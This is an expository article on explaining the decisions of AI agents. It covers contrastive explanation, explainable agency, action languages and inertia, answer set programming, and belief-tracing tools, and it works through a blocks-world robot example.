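# Explaining why an AI agent acted: declarative reasoning in dynamic environments

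## What an explanation of an agent's decision must contain

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Part of it deals with agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe their surroundings, decide what to do and act to reach goals, such as a robot that tidies a table or a program that books travel. Agents usually work in dynamic environments, which change through the agent's own actions, other agents and outside events. Explaining an agent's decision means giving the reasons it acted. Whether anyone can recover those reasons depends a good deal on how the agent decides. One long-standing approach is to write the agent's knowledge and goals as explicit statements, so that an algorithm can later find the statements that led to a given action.

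*Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, by Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, describes a robot that arranges toys and blocks on a tabletop. In one scene, a blue block sits on an orange block, and the robot has to put a toy pig on the orange one. It plans to pick up the blue block first. A person who told the robot where to put the pig, without mentioning a blue block, might reasonably ask why it plans to do that.

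A log would contain an entry such as "step 0: pick up blue block", which is accurate, but the person already saw the arm move. A feature-importance method would score parts of the camera image by how much they affected the output. Researchers usually draw these scores as a heatmap, and they might be highest around the blue block. The heatmap would show which part of the image influenced the decision but not what the robot was trying to do, because a robot trying to tidy the blue block away and a robot trying to reach what was under it could produce the same heatmap. The robot's own answer was that it had to put the pig on the orange block, and that the blue block was on top of the orange one. This answer explains the action by giving a goal and a belief, where "belief" means only a statement that the robot's program currently treats as true. The listener supplies the unstated fact that the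 pig cannot go on a block that something else already covers.

The log entry covers what happened, and the answer covers why. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of over 250 social science publications on explanation, distinguishes what, how and why questions by the reasoning they require. Saying what happened requires inferring other events from the observed ones. Explaining how it happened requires finding the causes without which it would not have happened. Explaining why requires imagining a different course of events and comparing it with the actual one. For example, if the blue block had been on the table, the robot would have gone straight for the pig. A log doesn't include this comparison because it records only events that took place.

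### Perceiving, reasoning, acting

The robot takes a camera image, and a probabilistic algorithm identifies the objects in it, their attributes and their relative positions. The robot records each finding that has a high enough probability as a statement, for example that the blue block is above the orange block. It combines these statements with what its designers told it about the domain, computes a plan, and carries out an action. Then it takes a new image, updates its knowledge, and repeats the process. An error can enter at any stage. If the algorithm misidentifies which block is on top, the robot may reason correctly from that mistake and still choose a bad action, and a good explanation has to show where the error occurred.

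Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, call this kind of agent deliberative because it keeps a symbolic model of its world and plans ahead. They contrast it with reactive agents, which respond to stimuli without a model of the world. There is less to explain about a reactive agent's action, because the agent has no long-term plan and only produces the response that goes with a given stimulus.

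The reasoning in the middle of the loop is declarative, which means that the designer states what is true, what is possible and what the agent should achieve, and a general-purpose solver searches for a course of action. Sridharan (2023), in *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics*, gives examples of such statements in plain words: picking up an object causes it to be in the robot's hand; the robot cannot pick up an object that lies below another; books are usually in the study, though cookbooks are in the kitchen. Rule languages such as answer set programming put these statements into a form that a solver can process. A conventional program for the tabletop would instead be a list of instructions: check whether anything covers the target block, lift it off, put it down, fetch the pig. The programmer had a reason for putting the steps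 in that order, but the reason need not appear in the code. A trained neural network stores its competence as numerical weights, and no particular weight stands for the fact that a covered block is unavailable.

The solver works from these statements, so they contain the reasons for its decision. The exception is when two plans are equally good. The solver then returns one of them because of the order in which it searched, and there is no deeper reason to report. Finding the right statements can be hard, because even a short plan may depend on a great many of them, and most will be irrelevant to what the person asked.

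### Sequences of decisions

Much of the best-known work on explanation grew up around systems that make one decision at a time, such as image classifiers. *From Features to Actions* (2026) sets out the contrast in symbols. A classifier implements a fixed mapping y = f(x), and an explanation concerns one input x and one output y. An agent produces a trajectory

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

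where s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t the action it takes and o_t the observation it receives. Success and failure belong to the whole trajectory. Every step can look sensible by itself while the sequence fails, as when the robot sets the blue block down in a perfectly good free spot that it will need two steps later.

In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that a trajectory cannot be explained by applying methods made for classifiers to each action in turn. Their example is a policy network, a neural network that selects an agent's next action. Feature attribution can show which inputs influenced the selection, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. By their definition, each choice in a sequence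 may depend on earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states, and an explanation may have to mention any of them.

In the blocks example, lifting the blue block is not itself a goal but makes a later step possible, so the explanation must include that future step. It must also include the past, since the robot may refuse to pick up the pig because it is still holding the blue block from the previous step. Now suppose a person removes the blue block while the arm is still moving, and the robot drops that step from its plan. The robot must explain its original plan by citing a belief that is now false, and the revision by citing the new observation. An explainer that consults only the present state of the world will explain the original plan incorrectly.

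Baier and colleagues list changes of plan among the field's open questions, together with events that the agent's model did not capture. They also point out that people may want different things explained: the sequence of decisions and what led to it, how the decision-making algorithm works, or the environment as the agent models it. "Why did you lift the blue block?" could come from an owner who wants to know the purpose, an engineer who suspects a fault in the planner, or someone who can see that there is no blue block. Explicit statements about goals and the world are most useful for answering the first and third of these people, but they give little information about how the solver searched.

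### How people explain what others do

A complete answer to any of these questions would be very long, and few people would want one. Two findings from research on human explanation suggest what people want instead.

The first finding Miller lists is that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, where Q is something they expected or would have found more natural. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" is good if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but not if they wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain either action equally well. The right answer depends on the foil, which the questioner may never state.

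Contrastive questions mostly make the designer's job easier. An explanation of why the robot picked up the blue block rather than the pig needs to mention only that the blue block was covering the pig's destination. It can omit the block's weight, the gripper's strength and the layout of the table. The difficulty is identifying the foil. Miller reports an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton against treating every "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?" by default. Answering that version, Lipton argues, requires giving all the causes of P, which would make the explanation enormous again.

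Miller himself cites two dissenters from this finding, Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, with no foil in mind. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), a study of the explanations that people expect robots to give, only two of the collected explanations explicitly mentioned an alternative action. This is only weak evidence against Miller's claim, which is about what people want to know when they ask a question, because an answer can respond to a foil without naming it. When someone asked the blocks robot why it had not picked up the pig first, it replied that the blue block was on the orange block, which is a contrastive answer that mentions no alternative. Still, the result suggests that agents should not spell out the contrast in every explanation.

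The other finding concerns deliberate action. In *Folk Theory of Mind*, the psychologist Malle (2005) argues that people distinguish sharply between what someone does on purpose and what merely happens to them. They explain unintentional behaviour by causes and intentional behaviour, in about 80% of cases, by reasons. If the robot's gripper slips and the blue block falls, the slip is a cause, and it would be odd to ask what the robot hoped to achieve. If the robot lifts the block deliberately, people usually want its reasons, though they sometimes accept an explanation of what lay behind those reasons (the designers wanted a tidy robot) or what made the act possible (the gripper was wide enough).

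Malle (2000), in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, which gives researchers instructions for classifying explanations, recognises three types of reason:

| Type of reason | How to recognise it | In the blocks scene |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | It can be fulfilled | The pig should be on the orange block |
| Belief | It can be true or false | The blue block is on the orange block |
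| Valuing | It is a liking or attitude, neither fulfilled nor true | Putting blocks on the table is better than stacking them |

Malle attaches two conditions to reasons. First, they must reflect how the agent saw things at the time. "She thought she was late" explains why a student rushed off, even if she had plenty of time. Second, the agent's beliefs and desires must together make the action reasonable. An explainer can then mention one reason and trust the listener to infer the rest, which is why the robot never had to say that covered blocks are unavailable. In the case of the helpful person who removed the block, the first condition means that the robot's old belief explains its old plan, whether or not that belief was true.

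Beliefs and desires are better suited to explaining an agent programmed with explicit goals and beliefs than to explaining a person, because the agent's program does consult a stored goal before it acts. Psychologists do not assume that beliefs and desires are what truly causes human behaviour. Everyday psychology, as Miller puts it, "describes how we think we think". People also seem willing to use this vocabulary for robots. In the 2025 study of expected robot explanations, most of the human-like explanations referred to perception, desire or thinking. Very few referred to the robot's feelings, which makes valuings the doubtful case, since in people they express a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, avoid this problem by treating a valuing as a recorded preference for one option over another, which a robot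 can have without liking anything.

### Explainable agency

What would an agent need in order to give explanations of this kind after hours of independent work? Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, gave the general ability the name "explainable agency". They had in mind a robot that receives instructions, carries out a mission with little or no supervision, and then sits through a debriefing. They thought this far harder than explaining single choices as they arise, in the way a recommender system might. Such an agent, in their view, needs four abilities:

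- It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it chose as it did.
- It can report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the listener requires, and connect them to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and can discuss what it would have done in other circumstances.
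- It can put all this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities, whatever notation it uses internally.

An ordinary log gives an agent only about half of the second ability. Answering contrastive questions requires the alternatives named in the first ability, and the third ability covers what is specific to dynamic environments. Langley and colleagues add that an agent with all four abilities could still explain itself badly, so they want people to judge its explanations by rating them and by trying to predict what the agent will do next.

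In 2017 they knew of no system that met all four requirements. Two earlier projects, for simulated air combat and for small military units, had come close. Their agents recorded their decisions, gave reasons on request and answered some counterfactual questions, but they used stored knowledge to react to events and did not generate their own plans. Sridharan has since built the blocks robot's later architecture around the requirements. However, in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work could explain why a particular step was in a plan but had not explored how a robot might explain its choice between two whole plans. For example, a robot asked to bring a drink may find a valid plan for each drink in the kitchen. Their method compares the plans by cost, expected duration and number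 of tasks.

Langley and colleagues also list the components an agent needs. The first is an episodic memory that records the states and actions the agent considered while planning, its reasons for preferring some options to others, what it then did, and any anomaly that made it revise the plan. The second is a way to interpret a question and retrieve the relevant part of that memory. The third is a representation of the domain, the agent's choices and its criteria in terms that can support an explanation. Memory and retrieval both depend on this representation. If the robot's record contains "pick up blue block" but its language cannot express that one block is on another, no search of the record will find the reason for the action.

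## Describing a changing world in rules

Before an algorithm can find the reason for an action, someone has to write down what actions do and when they are possible. A tabletop with two blocks is small enough to do this in full. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot that must pick up an orange block that has a blue block on top of it. The robot picks up the blue block at step 0, puts it down at step 1, and picks up the orange block at step 2. This plan follows from eight general statements about blocks and hands, a description of the starting position, and an assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

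### Effects, constraints and impossible actions

A fluent is a property of the world that can change over time. For example, on(blue, orange) is true while the blue block is on the orange one, and in_hand(blue) is true while the robot holds the blue block. Statics are properties that no action changes, such as a block's colour in this domain.

*Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gomez, Sridharan and Riley, 2019) uses an action language, a notation for describing how actions change fluents. The language has three kinds of statement. A causal law gives an effect of an action. A state constraint connects fluents that hold at the same moment. An executability condition gives circumstances in which an action is impossible. In the table, X and Y stand for any objects, and ¬ means "it is false that".

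| Kind | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Causal law | pickup(X) causes in_hand(X) | Picking up a block puts it in the robot's hand |
| Causal law | putdown(X, Y) causes on(X, Y) | Putting a block down on something leaves it on that thing |
| State constraint | below(Y, X) if on(X, Y) | If X is on Y, then Y is below X |
| State constraint | ¬on(X, Y) if in_hand(X) | A block in the hand is not on anything |
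| State constraint | ¬in_hand(X) if on(X, Y) | A block that is on something is not in the hand |
| Executability condition | impossible pickup(X) if below(X, Y) | The robot cannot pick up a block that has something on it |
| Executability condition | impossible pickup(X) if in_hand(Y) | The robot cannot pick up anything while it is holding something |
| Executability condition | impossible putdown(X, Y) if ¬in_hand(X) | The robot cannot put down a block that it is not holding |

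The law about putting blocks down and the ban on lifting covered blocks are slightly simplified from those for Mota and Sridharan's robot. The law about picking blocks up comes from Gomez and colleagues. The other statements are everyday facts added to complete the example.

State constraints account for indirect effects. The causal law for picking up mentions only the hand, but once the blue block is in the hand, the fourth statement implies that it is no longer on the orange block. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, and the spoon resting in the cup moves with it. Gomez and colleagues handle a similar case with a constraint that any object in the robot's hand has the same location as the robot, so the law for moving need not list everything the robot might be carrying.

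### What an action leaves unchanged

Anyone watching the robot lift the blue block would say that the orange block is still on the table, but none of the eight statements implies this. They describe only what changes, so classical logic allows the possibility that lifting one block makes the other disappear. The frame problem is the difficulty of describing what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

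The designer could write a statement for each property that an action leaves unchanged. One statement would record that picking up a block does not move the other blocks, and another that it does not change their colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, because most actions do not affect most properties, a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these statements. A household robot with 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000.

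The usual solution replaces the list with one general assumption, the common sense law of inertia: a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that it changed. Gomez and colleagues write it as two rules, in which holds(F, I) means that fluent F is true at step I:

```
holds(F, I+1)  ← holds(F, I),  not ¬holds(F, I+1)
¬holds(F, I+1) ← ¬holds(F, I), not holds(F, I+1)
```

Under the first rule, a fluent that is true at one step is also true at the next unless something implies that it is false there. The second rule does the same for false fluents. The orange block is on the table at step 0, and nothing implies that it has left by step 1, so it is still there. The blue block is on the orange block at step 0. Picking it up puts it in the hand, which implies that it is not on the orange block at step 1, so inertia doesn't keep it there.

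Some fluents must be exempt from inertia. If inertia applied to "below", the orange block would still count as below the blue one after the robot lifted the blue one away, so the robot could never pick up the orange one. Gomez and colleagues call such a fluent a defined fluent. The program recalculates its value at each step, in this case from what is on what.

The law of inertia has an open-ended list of exceptions, and each exception has to remove an earlier conclusion. Classical logic cannot express the law because adding a statement never removes a conclusion. Researchers developed several logics that allow this, and the encyclopedia describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved. Philosophers still debate the broader problem of how a mind with an enormous stock of beliefs could tell which ones to reconsider after an action. This problem does not arise for the blocks robot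 because its designers decided in advance which fluents exist.

### Rules, reducts and answer sets

The word "not" in the inertia rules needs an exact meaning, which answer set programming (ASP) supplies. ASP is a rule language into which a translator program can convert action-language statements. A typical rule has the form

a ← b₁, …, bₘ, not c₁, …, not cₙ

and licenses the conclusion a, its head, when every b is established and there is no ground for concluding any c. Everything to the right of the arrow is the body. A rule with no body is a fact. A rule with no head is a constraint, and it excludes any solution in which its body is true.

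The "not" here is default negation. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) explains "not a" as true when the rules cannot derive a. This is weaker than ¬a, which requires a positive reason to think a is false. Suppose the camera cannot see the top of the orange block. If the rule for a free block requires only "not covered", the robot will conclude that this one is free, since it has no evidence of anything on it. With "¬covered" in the rule instead, the robot cannot reach that conclusion until it has looked. A cautious designer would use the second rule for anything breakable.

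Default negation makes a program's meaning circular. Whether there is a ground for c depends on what the other rules conclude, and they may in turn depend on whether there is a ground for c. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, broke the circle in 1988 with a definition that starts from a guess. Take any set M of conclusions and simplify the program as if M were correct:

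1. Delete every rule whose body contains "not c" for some c in M.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules, because M makes them true.

The simplified program is called the reduct. It contains no default negation, so applying its rules until nothing new appears gives all its consequences. If those consequences are exactly M, then M is an answer set, which Gelfond and Lifschitz call a stable model.

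Here is a program about the orange block on its own:

```
block(orange)
covered(orange) ← on(blue, orange)
free(orange)    ← block(orange), not covered(orange)
```

Guess that M = {block(orange), free(orange)}. Since covered(orange) is not in M, the third rule stays but loses its "not" condition, and the reduct is

```
block(orange)
covered(orange) ← on(blue, orange)
free(orange)    ← block(orange)
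```

The fact gives block(orange), and the third rule then gives free(orange). The second rule gives nothing, because no fact puts the blue block on the orange one. The consequences are exactly M, so M is an answer set.

The guess M = {block(orange), covered(orange)}, in which the block is covered, fails. The first step deletes the third rule, and the remaining rules imply only block(orange), so no rule supports covered(orange). Every conclusion in an answer set can be derived from the rules, which makes it possible to ask for the reasons behind it.

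If we add the fact on(blue, orange), the old conclusions no longer form an answer set, even with the new fact included, because the reduct now yields covered(orange), which is missing from them. The only answer set is {block(orange), on(blue, orange), covered(orange)}, so we can no longer conclude that the orange block is free. Reasoning in which a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion is called nonmonotonic. An agent in a changing world depends on it because its conclusions rest partly on what it has not yet seen.

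A program can also have several answer sets, or none. Gelfond and Lifschitz give the pair of rules p ← not q and q ← not p, which has two answer sets, {p} and {q}, and the single rule p ← not p, which has none. They excluded both programs from their definition because they wanted each program to have one definite meaning. Answer set programming later made use of both cases. A programmer writes rules so that each answer set is one solution to a problem, and if the program has no answer sets, the problem has no solution.

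### Planning as a search for an answer set

In planning, the solutions are courses of action. Researchers discussed the idea from 1995 onwards, and Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022), in *Answer Set Planning*, survey what followed. The first task is to attach step numbers to the statements about blocks. Three of the eight become

```
holds(in_hand(X), I+1) ← occurs(pickup(X), I)
holds(below(Y, X), I)  ← holds(on(X, Y), I)
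¬occurs(pickup(X), I)  ← holds(below(X, Y), I)
```

and the others follow the same pattern. The program also needs facts for the starting position and the two inertia rules. Three more rules turn it into a planner for plans of n actions:

```
1 {occurs(A, I) : action(A)} 1 ← step(I), I < n
goal ← holds(in_hand(orange), n)
← not goal
```

The first is a choice rule, which requires exactly one action at each step before n without specifying which. The second defines the goal, and the third excludes every answer set in which the goal is not reached. Son and colleagues prove that, for any consistent domain description, the answer sets of such a program match the sequences of states and actions that reach the goal.

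With only two blocks, a person can work out by hand what the solver computes. At step 0 the robot's hand is empty, so it cannot put anything down, and it cannot pick up the orange block because the blue one is on top of it. The only possible action is to pick up the blue block. At step 1 its hand is full, so it has to put the blue block down, either on the table or back on the orange block. At step 2 it can pick up either block if the blue one is on the table, but only the blue one if it is back on the orange block.

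The rules therefore allow three sequences of three actions, and only one of them ends with the orange block in the hand:

| Step | What holds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue on orange, orange on table, hand empty | Pick up blue |
| 1 | Blue in hand, orange on table | Put blue on the table |
| 2 | Blue on table, orange on table, hand empty | Pick up orange |
| 3 | Orange in hand, blue on table | None: the goal holds |

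If n is 1 or 2, the program has no answer set, so no shorter plan exists. The plan includes the put-down at step 1 only because the hand can hold just one block at a time. Without that executability condition, the robot could pick up the orange block at step 1.

The answer set contains the whole table, beliefs as well as actions, so an algorithm can take any entry and build a justification, a structure that derives the entry from facts and rules. Which entries are available depends on how the designer chose to represent the world. *Fages' Theorem and Answer Set Programming* reproduces an early blocks-world program by Ilkka Niemelä in which moving a block is a single action and there is no hand. A robot using that program could explain why it moved the blue block, but not why it put the block down before reaching for the next one.

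Son and colleagues call these plans "optimistic" when an action can have more than one outcome. If the rules say that a gripper sometimes drops things, an answer set shows that the robot can reach the goal but doesn't guarantee that it will. The robot needs further rules to correct its beliefs when something unexpected happens.

### Preferences as penalties

Suppose the table also holds a green block with nothing on top of it. The robot can now put the blue block on the table or on the green block, and both plans reach the goal in three actions. The program has two answer sets and no rule for preferring one over the other. If the owner dislikes stacks, the designer could add a constraint that forbids them, but then the robot would have no plan when the table was full.

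A weak constraint attaches a penalty to an undesirable solution instead of excluding it. Calimeri, Faber and colleagues (2019), in *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format*, the standard for the language, define the notation. The dislike of stacks looks like this:

```
:~ occurs(putdown(X, Y), I), block(Y). [1@1, X, I]
```

Each time the robot puts a block on another block, the plan incurs a penalty of 1 at priority level 1. The plan that uses the table has a total penalty of 0 and the plan that uses the green block has a total of 1, so the solver returns the first. The solver counts identical bracketed entries only once, so the X and I at the end are needed to count each stacking separately. Without them, a plan that stacked five blocks would incur the same penalty as a plan that stacked one.

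Levels rank penalties by priority, so no amount of lower-level penalties can outweigh a higher-level one. The solver compares totals at the highest level first and compares lower levels only if the higher ones tie. If level 2 penalises endangering a glass and level 1 penalises stacking, a plan that stacks seven blocks beats a plan that endangers one glass. If the two best plans tie at every level, both are optimal.

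A weak constraint is a convenient way to represent a preference, such as preferring the table to the green block. It also changes how the robot can truthfully explain why it didn't use the green block. The robot can answer that it could have used the block but the result would have been worse by a stated amount, whereas under a strict constraint it would have to answer that it couldn't use the block.

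### The costs of writing it all down

Son and colleagues count ten basic rules and one constraint for a simple planner, where a conventional program might need thousands of lines. Describing the domain is harder, because a missing rule can ruin a plan without any warning. A robot that lacked the rule about covered blocks would plan to grab the orange block straight away.

Mota and Sridharan measured this effect by removing five rules (two causal laws and three executability conditions) from their robot's knowledge. They gave the robot 100 planning problems based on real tabletop scenes and 100 based on simulated ones. Without the five rules, 55% of the plans for real scenes and 43% of those for simulated scenes were incorrect, meaning they led to undesirable outcomes and failed to reach the goal. After the robot learned rules to fill the gaps, none of its plans were incorrect.

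When an action's result differed from the robot's prediction, the robot simulated the same action from many starting positions, trained a decision tree to separate the cases that went wrong from the rest, and turned the tree's reliable branches into candidate rules. Over 20 runs, 69.2% of the rules it learned were exactly right, and it recovered 78.3% of the missing rules. Most of the errors were rules with an unnecessary condition. Counting these as correct raised the figures to 96% and 95.1%.

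These are good results for a small domain. The scenes had at most nine objects, and the researchers knew which rules were missing. The robot built its new rules from fluents it already had, so somebody still has to decide which fluents to give it.

Another problem is the number of rules that a large domain produces. Most solvers cannot work with variables directly, so a program called a grounder first replaces each rule with its instances. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) explains that a rule with variables is an abbreviation for all the rules formed by replacing those variables with the program's objects. With two blocks and a table, there are four possible facts about what is on what, so the first inertia rule has 12 instances over three steps. With 100 blocks and 50 steps, it has 500,000. A rule that mentions three different blocks has almost a million instances for every step.

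Grounders discard many instances that cannot affect the result, but often not enough of them. *Diminution* (2025) cites planning problems in which grounding takes so long that an ASP planner fails in most cases with only a few hundred objects. *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (2026) tests several remedies. Lazy grounding produces instances during the search, as the solver needs them. Compilation replaces some rules with small programs that check them without grounding. Body-decoupled grounding rewrites a rule so that the grounder can treat its conditions separately, although ordinary grounding is faster when a rule has few conditions. Users can choose which rules to compile or rewrite, so speed depends partly on their skill.

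Solving also takes time, and a changing environment limits the time available. Pacenza (2019), in *Reasoning in Highly Reactive Environments*, considers agents such as cleaning robots and video-game characters, which must make repeated decisions, each within a short time. A standard ASP system of the time started each computation from scratch, even if only one fact had changed. Pacenza instead kept the ground rules from earlier rounds and added only the new ones. This shortened grounding but lengthened solving, because the stored program kept growing.

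ASP can still be used beyond toy problems. Son and colleagues report that the Swiss railways use an extended ASP solver to route and schedule trains, and that telling a solver which choices to try first made some planning problems up to a hundred times faster to solve. But these gains require extra work from the designer, who must adapt the solver or its instructions to the problem.

Gomez and colleagues limit what their robots must reason about by planning at two levels of detail. The robot first plans in terms of rooms and whole objects. For each action in that plan, it then reasons about only the relevant grid cells and parts of objects, such as the handle of a cup. Probabilistic algorithms handle the physical movement. The rules can therefore explain why the robot went to fetch the cup, but not why its arm took the exact path it did.

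## Tracing a belief back through the rules that support it

An answer set contains the robot's beliefs but doesn't show which depend on which. To explain a belief, an algorithm has to find the rule that produced it, then the rules that produced that rule's conditions, and so on back to the facts. The idea dates back to expert systems, early AI programs that gave advice by applying rules. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues write in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) that the first generation of these systems could explain a decision only by showing the inference rules that led to it.

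Mota and Sridharan adapted the idea to rules with default negation, so that their tabletop robot could answer questions about its beliefs. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Select the rules whose head matches the belief.
2. Replace the variables in each rule's body with particular objects and steps, and check whether the answer set supports the resulting conditions.
3. For each rule that passes, add a branch to a tree that has the belief at its root, and store the rule and its conditions there.
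4. Treat those conditions as new beliefs and repeat the first three steps, until no rule supports anything at the end of any branch.

Suppose the robot is carrying out its three-step plan for picking up the orange block. Someone asks why it believes the orange block is clear at step 2, meaning that nothing is on top of it. The rules given earlier express this through "below", so the example needs one more rule. With only two blocks it is short:

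```
holds(clear(orange), I) ← ¬holds(on(blue, orange), I)
```

No other rule has a matching head, because "clear" is a defined fluent and inertia does not apply to it. Two rules could support the next belief to explain, that the blue block is not on the orange one at step 2. The constraint that a block in the hand is not on anything does not apply, since the robot has already put the blue block down. The inertia rule applies, because the blue block was not on the orange one at step 1 either. The constraint explains that earlier belief, since the robot was holding the blue block at step 1.

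| Belief | Step | Rule that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The orange block is clear | 2 | Definition of "clear" |
| The blue block is not on the orange block | 2 | Inertia |
| The blue block is not on the orange block | 1 | A block in the hand is not on anything |
| The blue block is in the hand | 1 | Picking up a block puts it in the hand |
| The robot picks up the blue block | 0 | Choice rule: one action at each step |

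The inertia rule also has a "not" condition, which requires that there be no ground for concluding that the blue block is back on the orange one. The answer set meets this condition because it does not contain that conclusion. No rule has a "not" in its head, so the branch ends at this condition.

A trace can use only the rules that the robot has. In one of Mota and Sridharan's examples, someone asks the robot why it believed that a white block was on a green can. The robot had put the block there itself, but it could not answer correctly until it learned the rule that putting a block down on something leaves it there. The researchers also asked 100 questions about beliefs in real scenes and 100 in simulated ones, and compared the answers with reference answers prepared partly by hand. With some rules missing, about 96% of the statements in the answers about real scenes belonged there, and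 the answers included about 96% of the statements they should have. For simulated scenes, the figures were 95% and 91%. All four figures rose to 100% once the robot could use the rules it had learned. Some of these traces are very short, though, because a belief about the starting position goes straight back to an observation.

### Inertia and the length of a trace

The trace above uses inertia once. If the robot leaves the orange block alone and someone asks the same question about step 50, the trace uses inertia 49 times, and 48 of those lines add nothing that the person wants to know.

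*Generating Commonsense Explanations with Answer Set Programming* (Muñiz Castro, 2024) gives a worked example using xclingo, an explanation tool built around the ASP solver clingo. In a 23-step plan, block 14 starts on block 11, moves to the table at step 16 and moves onto block 13 at step 22. When xclingo included inertia, its explanation of the block's final position had 26 lines, 20 of which showed only that the block had not moved. Without the inertia steps, the explanation had six lines.

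A trace can also be too short. Muñiz Castro's fastest program for the same problem had a rule that a block is wherever the robot has just moved it, regardless of where it was before. The rule is correct and produces good plans, but it doesn't connect a block's new position to its old one, so the explanation contained only the last move. To recover the earlier moves, he added the block's previous position as a condition. This didn't change which plans were possible, but it tripled the solving time, from 1.2 to 3.6 seconds. He then found the plan with the fast program and explained it with the slow one, which cut the total time by 41%. The drawback is that the explanation comes from a program that the planner didn't use.

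Even programs that always have the same answer sets can give different explanations. Muñiz Castro describes two circuits, each with a light and two switches. In one, the light is on if switch 1 is down, or if switch 1 is up and switch 2 is down. In the other, the light is on if either switch is down. The light behaves identically in both. But when both switches are down, switch 1 alone explains the light in the first circuit, while in the second each switch is a sufficient explanation by itself. A designer who rewrites a robot's rules to make them run faster may therefore change the explanations for the robot's actions without changing the actions.

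### Three explanations of one conclusion

Eiter and colleagues compare xclingo with two other tools, xASP2 and s(CASP), on a small program about the manager of a group of animal musicians:

```
sold(D)     ← donkey(D), old(D), not musician(D)
musician(D) ← donkey(D), not sold(D)
old(D)      ← donkey(D), age(D, A), A > 10
donkey(d)
age(d, 25)
```

Under the program's rules, the manager sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the manager sells it. The program has two answer sets. Donkey d is old in both, but one contains sold(d) and the other contains musician(d). Each tool has to explain sold(d).

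**xclingo** builds a support graph. Muñiz Castro defines it for a program P in which every rule has a label, and a set of conclusions I that satisfies all the rules. The graph is a triple G = (I, E, λ), where I supplies the nodes, E is a set of arrows between them, and λ assigns a rule to each conclusion. It must meet two conditions:

- The rule λ(p) has p in its head, its whole body is true in I, and the arrows into p come from exactly those conditions in the body that have no "not".
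- No two conclusions have the same rule, where each instance of a rule with variables counts as a separate rule.

A support graph without cycles is called an explanation. Cycles are excluded because of pairs of rules such as a ← b and b ← a. The set {a, b} satisfies both rules, and each conclusion has a rule to support it, but each depends only on the other. Muñiz Castro proves that, if no rule has alternatives in its head, the sets with a cycle-free support graph are exactly the program's answer sets.

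For the donkey, xclingo draws arrows from donkey(d) and old(d) to sold(d). The graph omits the condition "not musician(d)", so a reader could easily conclude that the manager has to sell every old donkey.

One answer set can have a great many support graphs, because several rules may support each conclusion. Muñiz Castro's example is a row of hills, each with a captain and two riflemen. The riflemen fire when their captain signals, and every captain after the first signals on hearing a shot from the previous hill. Either rifleman's shot is enough, so every hill doubles the number of explanations. With 20 hills, the answer set has 61 conclusions and over a million explanations.

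**xASP2**, which Alviano, Trieu and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*, introduced, also accounts for the conditions with "not". It starts from the answer set and works as follows:

1. It finds the conclusions that are false whatever one assumes, for example because no rule could ever produce them.
2. It looks for a set of further conclusions to assume false, such that applying the rules from there rebuilds the whole answer set. Among the sets that work, it picks one of the smallest.
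3. It applies the rules again from this starting point and records a reason for each conclusion, true or false.
4. It links every conclusion to the ones it came from, and keeps only the part of the graph that leads to the conclusion in question.

In the donkey program, the rules yield old(d) at once and then stop, because sold(d) and musician(d) can each be derived only if the other is false. If xASP2 treats musician(d) as false, the rule for selling applies and the answer set is complete. The graph for sold(d) therefore has the same parts as xclingo's, plus the facts behind old(d) and a node that marks "musician(d) is false" as an assumption.

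A small set of assumptions is better because an explanation stops at each one without giving a reason for it. xASP2 finds the set with its own ASP program. One weak constraint adds a penalty for each assumption, and another, at a higher priority level, adds a penalty for assuming what the person asked about. Sometimes this assumption is unavoidable, as when xASP2 can explain why the donkey is not a musician only by assuming that it isn't one.

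The smallest set of assumptions need not be unique. *Generating explanations for answer set programming applications* (Trieu, Son and colleagues, 2021), which describes a forerunner of xASP2, gives a program in which b holds if a is absent, a requires k, and both a and k require b to be absent. One can assume that a is absent, which gives b directly, or that k is absent, which rules out a and so gives b. Each set contains one assumption, but the two sets lead to different explanations of the same conclusion in the same answer set.

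**s(CASP)** does not start from a finished answer set. It takes the question as a goal, finds a rule whose head matches, and tries to establish each condition in the body in the same way, backtracking when an attempt fails. The record of a successful search is already a proof tree, so s(CASP) needs no separate step to construct the explanation. For sold(d) the tree is

```
sold(d)
├─ donkey(d)
├─ old(d)
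│  ├─ donkey(d)
│  └─ age(d, 25)
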